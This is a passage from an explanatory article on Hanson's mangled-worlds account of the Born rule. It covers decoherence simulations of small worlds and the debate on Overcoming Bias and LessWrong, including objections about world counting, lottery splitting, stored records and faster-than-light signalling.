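The two papers also appear to differ on *v* and *w*. Weidner gives Hanson's condition as *v* = *w*, whereas Hanson requires *v* > *w*. Weidner's version is correct if *v* is the drift relative to the falling cutoff, which does equal *w*. In Hanson's equations, however, *v* is the drift of a world's actual log size. If that were equal to *w*, the cutoff would stay at a fixed measure while the worlds kept shrinking, and the unmangled ones would eventually disappear. With *v* > *w*, the number of unmangled worlds grows by a factor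 of about 1.84 per event for 70/30 splits, while the total number doubles.

### Do small worlds stay decoherent?

Whether ordinary quantum mechanics produces a cutoff depends on how much interference low-measure worlds experience. Many-worlds theorists usually neglect the interference that remains after decoherence. *Incoherent?* (2025) discusses Dawid and Thébault's objection that neglecting it assumes small amplitudes have small effects, and that this assumption is usually justified by the Born rule itself. Hanson avoids this circularity by comparing the interference with the small world's own size, but he still needs an estimate of the interference.

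Strasberg and Schindler calculated the decoherence of small worlds in a model small enough to solve exactly. The model is an isolated quantum system with one property, whose value is 0 or 1. Its state space has up to 25,000 dimensions, divided between the two values, and a random matrix weakly couples the two parts. The model includes no measurement and no collapse of the state.

They split the state according to the value of the property at 25 or 250 successive times, far enough apart for the system to settle in between. Each sequence of values is a history, comparable to a world with a series of recorded results. The Born probability of a "1" at each step equals the share of dimensions that belong to "1".

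Because 250 steps give 2²⁵⁰ histories, Strasberg and Schindler grouped them by their number of ones. They computed the overlap between each group's normalized state and that of every other group, and took the largest overlap as the group's coherence. Stable records of that number of ones are possible when the coherence is near 0, but not when it is near 1.

With equal subspaces and 25 steps, no clear pattern appeared. With 250 steps, coherence was low for groups whose number of ones was close to the expected 125, and rose almost to 1 farther away. In the larger system, the rise began about one standard deviation from the expected number. About a third of the Born probability lies outside one standard deviation, so the boundary does not cleanly separate Born from non-Born results.

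Unlike an even split, the 20/80 case can distinguish the Born rule from world counting. The Born rule predicts about 200 ones in 250 steps, while most histories by count have about 125. Strasberg and Schindler found the decoherent groups near the Born value, so the most numerous histories were among those that interfered strongly. Some signs of this appeared after only 25 steps, and a larger system did not always reduce the coherence.

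The pattern depends on weak coupling. It survived moderate coupling with some distortion, but at very strong coupling it had no evident relation to the Born frequencies, and successive values were no longer independent. Physicists expect decoherence only for properties that change slowly, and strong coupling makes this property change quickly. Strasberg and Schindler are sceptical that the effect could explain the Born rule in general, but say they do not know.

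As in Hanson's conjecture, the Schrödinger equation alone keeps histories near the Born frequencies well separated and disrupts the far more numerous others. But the paper doesn't cite Hanson, and the model contains no observers whose memories could change. Strasberg and Schindler also propose a different cause. They think an atypical sequence confines the system's microscopic state to a small, unusual part of the state space, where it can no longer suppress the interference.

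The coherence measure is evidence that the off-frequency groups' coherence is not simply mangling. Overlap is symmetric, and a group near the Born frequency overlaps little with any other group, so the off-frequency groups must be almost fully coherent with one another rather than with the large groups that would mangle them in Hanson's account. Mangling could still occur, because it requires only that the coherence between a large and a small world exceed their relative size, which can happen at very low coherence. The simulation results do not include that comparison.

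*Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* (Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with up to 60,000 dimensions and 200 steps. This time the system started in a state of definite energy, and the steps were too short for it to reach equilibrium between them. Histories with atypical frequencies again became strongly coherent, so the effect does not require the system to reach equilibrium between steps.

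It seems to depend on histories outnumbering the dimensions of the state space. In a 60,000-dimensional system, this happens after 16 binary steps. For a macroscopic object, the dimension grows exponentially with the number of particles, so the number of steps required grows in proportion to the number of particles. It is unclear whether real laboratory records involve that many steps.

Strasberg and colleagues also found that, in a sample of 1,000 histories, histories that differed at fewer steps tended to be more coherent, with average coherence varying by more than a factor of ten. This suggests that interference is strongest between similar worlds, which is relevant to local and global mangling. But they found no strong evidence that the most recent steps matter most, as they would if interference depended mainly on how recently two worlds had split.

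Weak interference can also damage records. In one of Strasberg and colleagues' models, *d* histories have random overlaps of about 1/√*d*, which is tiny for any pair when *d* is large. Yet even the best measurement of the final state identifies the right history at most about 85% of the time on average. This loss of reliable records under ordinary quantum evolution is part of what Hanson needs, but in this model it affects all histories, not just the small ones.

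*Decoherent Histories from Local Spectral Dephasing in Quantum Many-Body Systems* (2026) derives a condition for keeping every history decoherent, based on how a system's fluctuations are spread over frequency. If no narrow band of frequencies carries much of the weight, normalized interference stays small across the whole family of histories with high probability. This would not rule out mangling, because interference that is small by ordinary standards can still exceed the relative size of a very small world.

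## Reception and objections, 2001 to 2026, including Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson wanted to get rid of small branches long before his 2001 proposal. In *Re: Everett* (1997), a message to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology, he wrote that since about 1984 he had thought many worlds needed a way to "kill" them off. At that point he imagined a slight nonlinearity that would let a large branch change the physics of a similar but much smaller one enough to kill the creatures living there. When he was a graduate student in physics and philosophy of science, philosophers didn't take many worlds seriously and physicists thought the topic unsuitable for junior people. The 2001 proposal gets rid of small branches without the nonlinearity.

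Hanson posted a short first version of the paper on August 14, 2001. Two days later, a reader on the Extropians list replied in *Re: When Worlds Collide* (2001). The reader wondered whether we might live in a small world and be unable to notice, in which case an experiment shielded from the large worlds could reveal them. But the reader thought it more likely that small worlds contain no observers, which Hanson called a reasonable guess.

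The reader also asked about "medium" worlds, whose statistics are somewhat off but which are still too large to mangle. Hanson replied that after a billion measurements, even a frequency a billion times less probable than the most likely one is still very close to what the Born rule predicts. For an outcome with probability 0.7, the two differ by less than 0.0001.

The much longer 2003 paper followed. The press noticed the idea in February 2006, shortly before the second paper appeared. Besides the *New Scientist* story, Hanson lists a piece in *BBC Focus* and one from All Headline News called "The End Is Coming - For One Of Yourselves".

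### Yudkowsky's case for the idea

The longest public discussion began in May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote. Yudkowsky's posts later moved to the forum LessWrong. In *The Born Probabilities*, he points out that the squared-amplitude rule is the only nonlinear rule in quantum mechanics. If it is a separate law, someone who had computed the entire quantum state would still need to know that squared amplitude is a component's "degree of existence". Mangled worlds would make this extra fact unnecessary, because the people in the computed state would already find Born statistics in their records.

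Yudkowsky also explains how a linear theory could produce a nonlinear count of observers. He imagines a program that outputs positive integers encoding the successive states of a conscious being, and a second program that outputs the same integers with minus signs. The two outputs add to a string of zeros, but a program that prints zeros doesn't contain two conscious beings. Quantum components can cancel too, so the number of observers in a sum of components need not equal the total for the separate components.

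Yudkowsky was less impressed by the mathematics, and his first reaction to Hanson's paper was that it "isn't beautiful enough to be true". He wanted a derivation from first principles showing that mangling happens and that the cutoff is near the median measure size. He put the probability that Hanson was right at under 50%, and said it would be much lower if he knew of a single alternative that seemed equally reductionist. Hanson answered in the comments that he would give "something like mangled worlds" a probability of 1/4 or 1/3.

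One commenter replied that Hanson still needs an extra fact, that the world *count* is the degree of existence. Another made the same point years later in *[SEQ RERUN] Where Experience Confuses Physicists*, asking why anyone should be equally likely to be in each surviving world. The 2001 reader had raised it first, arguing that infinitely many worlds cannot be counted without a weighting, and that equal weights are as arbitrary as Born weights. Hanson answered that he distrusts infinities that are not limits of finite results.

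That answer covers only the infinite case, so Baxter's point about equal weights still applies to a finite number of worlds. But assuming equal weights is more ordinary than assuming a special law about squared amplitudes, since people do it whenever they reason about which of several similar observers they might be.

### Can anyone count worlds?

Wallace argues that the number of branches is undefined because a realistic macroscopic system has an infinite-dimensional state space and decoheres continuously, unlike textbook examples with two or three discrete splits. Hanson opened a Physics Forums thread, *Are World Counts the Key to Understanding the Born Rule?*, to ask whether this makes world counting incoherent in every context or only in some. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Wallace's argument refuted the whole proposal.

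Hanson's main defense is his comparison with entropy. He adds that vague boundaries between worlds don't remove the puzzle, because our world is clearly distinct from those where tests of the Born rule failed. One participant in the Physics Forums thread objected to the comparison. In statistical mechanics, ergodicity (roughly, the tendency of a system to spend equal time in equal regions of its state space) gives a reason to weight states equally, but nothing similar moves an observer among worlds.

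Yudkowsky at first found Wallace's argument unnerving, then came to doubt it. He reasoned that even if decoherence is continuous, a neuron either fires or doesn't, and a state halfway between two different minds may not be a person. So it might be possible to count observers even if branches can't be counted.

This defense makes Hanson's proposal harder to sustain. In the comments on *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, another of his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky says that by the time two brains differ by one neuron firing, too many particles are in different positions for either brain to have more than an exponentially tiny influence on the other. A sharper boundary between observers makes it harder for one world to mangle another. Yudkowsky's claim and Hanson's proposal can both be true only if small worlds are so small that even this tiny influence overwhelms them.

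In 2021 Saunders proposed dividing the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude and comparing how many contain each outcome. An outcome with measure 0.7 then gets seven branches for every three with an outcome of measure 0.3, and refining the division doesn't change the ratio. Saunders likens this to Boltzmann's method of counting equal cells in thermodynamics. His method avoids Wallace's problem and gives the Born rule without mangling, but only because measure determines what counts as one branch. Hanson wanted to explain why measure matters to someone who counts worlds by their records, and counting equal-amplitude branches assumes from the start that it does.

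### Do we live where decoherence is rare?

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the theory seems to make a false prediction about our surroundings. He first wrote that we should find ourselves in a universe where many decoherence events have already happened. Hanson corrected him, saying that the theory predicts "near the least feasible number" of past events, but agreed that it isn't clear whether this is true of our world.

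A theory based on counting worlds can favor less splitting because splitting makes worlds smaller as well as more numerous. If all worlds face the same cutoff, those that split fastest reach it first. For example, if several groups of worlds have equal total measure, every event is a 70/30 split, and the shared cutoff is the median measure size for 10,000 events, then a group that has been through 10,100 events has only about 28% as many survivors as a group that has been through 10,000. A group that has been through 10,200 has less than 1% as many.

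However, a group with only 9,900 events also has fewer survivors, about 30% as many, because it produced fewer worlds. The group whose rate of splitting matches the cutoff has the most survivors. Hanson's prediction therefore holds only if the slowest-splitting worlds set the cutoff. They might, since they are the largest and should be the best at mangling others, but this is one more assumption about where the cutoff lies.

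The prediction that the decoherence rate should be as low as possible is also hard to reconcile with everyday life. Air and sunlight constantly decohere every object around us, and life could presumably exist somewhere darker and colder. But the lowest possible rate might still be high if observers need warm bodies and a nearby star. Testing the prediction would require estimating the lowest rate at which observers can exist.

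### Winning the lottery by splitting the world

If probability depends on the number of worlds, people might be able to change the odds of an outcome by making more worlds in which it happens. In Hanson's Physics Forums thread, a participant called Ontoplankton described "Quantum Arson", a plan to burn a lot of things if you win the lottery, so that the extra entropy means you won in more worlds. A commenter on *The Born Probabilities* argued that mangled worlds is vulnerable to a similar trick, splitting the world many times after a win.

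Under plain world counting, the trick works. If one of 100 million equally large worlds contains a winner, 27 successive doublings turn it into about 134 million worlds, and most worlds then contain winners.

Splitting winning worlds does not increase the number that survive if the cutoff is where Hanson needs it. If a winning world splits into *G* equal parts, each part has a fraction *F* = 1/*G* of the original measure, so *FG* = 1 and the number of survivors near a given size does not change. The extra worlds are smaller, and mangling removes exactly enough of them to cancel the gain.

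Hanson's 2006 formula implies that splitting the winning worlds reduces the number of long-run survivors who won, so a gambler who believed it should start the fire after losing instead. With a background variance of 2,500, splitting each winning world into 1,000 parts reduces that number by about 11%, and splitting it into 10⁵⁰ parts reduces it by about 98%.

Nobody has noticed that burning things gives losers an advantage, which counts against the local version of mangling, where the variance is small. Burning a gram of paper releases roughly 15 kilojoules, which at room temperature raises entropy by about 4 × 10²⁴ in natural units. If each unit of entropy adds one log unit of splitting, the variance has to be around 10⁵³ to keep the distortion below 1%. The 10¹⁰ background events at the low end of Hanson's suggestions would supply far too little variance, though 10¹⁰⁰ would be plenty.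 Equating entropy with splitting is crude, but the shortfall at the low end is large.

The commenter on Yudkowsky's post had written that the trick should work *unless* there is a surprising amount of coherence between worlds with different lottery results. This exception amounts to the uniform cutoff of conjecture 4, since the trick fails only if worlds where the gambler lost can mangle worlds where the gambler won.

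### The stored-records test

A commenter on *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* proposed an experiment aimed at this condition. An experimenter tosses a quantum coin 100 times, with Born probability 1/4 of getting 0 and 3/4 of getting 1. After each toss, the experimenter sends the result to many secure storage sites and waits for all of them to confirm they have stored it.

Most of the resulting worlds contain about 50 zeros, while the Born rule predicts about 25. The commenter couldn't see how those worlds could be mangled, since no larger world has anything like the same records. If those worlds survive, mangled worlds predicts a violation of the Born rule whenever experimenters store their results widely enough. The commenter doubted that such a violation would occur and concluded that the theory is wrong.

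Hanson replied that such storage sites are not at all secure against mangling, and that quantum error correction might do better. Yudkowsky added that whatever moves a world away from the others also tends to make it smaller. He argued that the larger worlds don't have to be close to mangle a smaller one, because together they are so much larger that even a tiny stray flow of amplitude from them would be enough.

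The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that writing the results on blackboards moves the small world away from the others without reducing its total measure. A larger world can mangle it only if some of the larger world's amplitude reaches configurations where every blackboard shows the same sequence of zeros and ones. The probability of that sequence appearing spontaneously on many blackboards is far less than the small world's measure.

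The numbers support the commenter. Although a particular sequence with 50 zeros has a measure of only 4.5 × 10⁻³⁷, changing one of its zeros to a one gives a world with only √3 times the amplitude. For leakage from that neighbor to match the amplitude already present, the amplitude for all the stored copies of that result to flip from 1 to 0 would have to be about 0.58. Even if the contributions from every world with ones in place of some of the zeros added up without any cancellation, the flip amplitude would have to be about 0.008. With two independent copies, each would need a flip amplitude of about 0.09, which is larger than any ink mark has, and the amplitude required of each copy rises with the number of copies.

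This estimate leaves out background events, which divide each sequence into enormous numbers of much smaller worlds. Leakage might still overwhelm the smallest of these. But the leakage must also spread over all those worlds, and Hanson's argument does not show that it would be concentrated on the ones he needs to remove.

Global mangling doesn't answer the objection by itself, because it only makes the time since two worlds split irrelevant, and the commenter's point is that their records differ. The small worlds could be mangled by larger worlds with the *same* 100 results and a different background history. Such worlds are much easier to reach, but then each sequence of results has its own cutoff, and counting worlds gives the wrong probabilities again. This is a concrete reason to doubt the uniform cutoff that *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* questioned.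 It is the most serious objection readers raised, because it concerns the physical process of mangling and not just what to count.

### Does the small world's observer disappear?

Linearity raises a related problem. Write the state as a large component *L* plus a small one *s*. After any time, with *U* standing for the evolution over that time,

$$U(L+s) = UL + Us$$

The term *Us* is exactly what the small world would have become on its own, including its observer and the observer's memories. The large world adds its leakage to this term but does not alter it. In the comments on *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, one participant complained that mangled worlds seems to require us to ignore configurations with very small amplitudes. The participant wrote that these configurations are either there or not, and that if they aren't, the theory no longer uses the Schrödinger equation.

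*Collapse of the many-worlds interpretation* (2021), which criticizes Everett's theory and mentions Hanson in a footnote, likewise argues that unitarity requires every branch to exist, however atypical. Hanson accepts that these branches exist and disputes only whether their observers survive.

Yudkowsky's example of the two programs gives Hanson a partial defense. An observer doesn't exist merely because some term in a sum describes one. Anyone can write a state ψ as (ψ − φ) + φ, where φ describes any observer they like, without creating that observer. Whether an observer exists depends on the structure of the whole state, so if leakage swamps *Us* in the configurations that make up the observer, the observer may no longer exist.

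But *Us* is not an arbitrary term, because it developed from a real observer through an unbroken causal process. To destroy that observer's structure, the leakage has to land on nearly the same configurations. If it lands on configurations where a few particles are somewhere else, decoherence soon separates the two, and the original observer continues to exist alongside the leaked components. The linearity objection therefore doesn't refute mangling outright, but it makes the missing calculation more demanding, because Hanson has to show both that the leakage is large enough and that it lands on the right configurations.

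### Faster-than-light signals

Vaidman's warning about signalling concerns theories that delete small branches. Mangled worlds deletes nothing, as Weidner points out, so the warning doesn't apply directly. Under ordinary quantum mechanics, one experimenter can't change the Born probabilities of a distant experimenter's results.

But that protection covers Born probabilities, which Hanson's survivors follow only approximately. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of particles that always give matching results, "up" or "down" with equal probability. Bob sets up his laboratory to split into 1,000 equal worlds whenever he sees "up". As in the earlier example of uneven branching, Alice then sees "up" in about 47% of the long-run survivors instead of 50%. Bob could send her a message by choosing whether to switch the splitting on.

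At a variance of 10¹⁰, the share is about 49.999%. The effect also depends on counting worlds that span both laboratories. If Bob's splitting reaches Alice only through ordinary physical contact, it can't change her count before light from Bob could reach her. Hanson's survivor count doesn't specify how splitting spreads through space. A version of mangled worlds with measurable deviations from the Born rule would have to specify this before anyone could tell whether it permits signalling.
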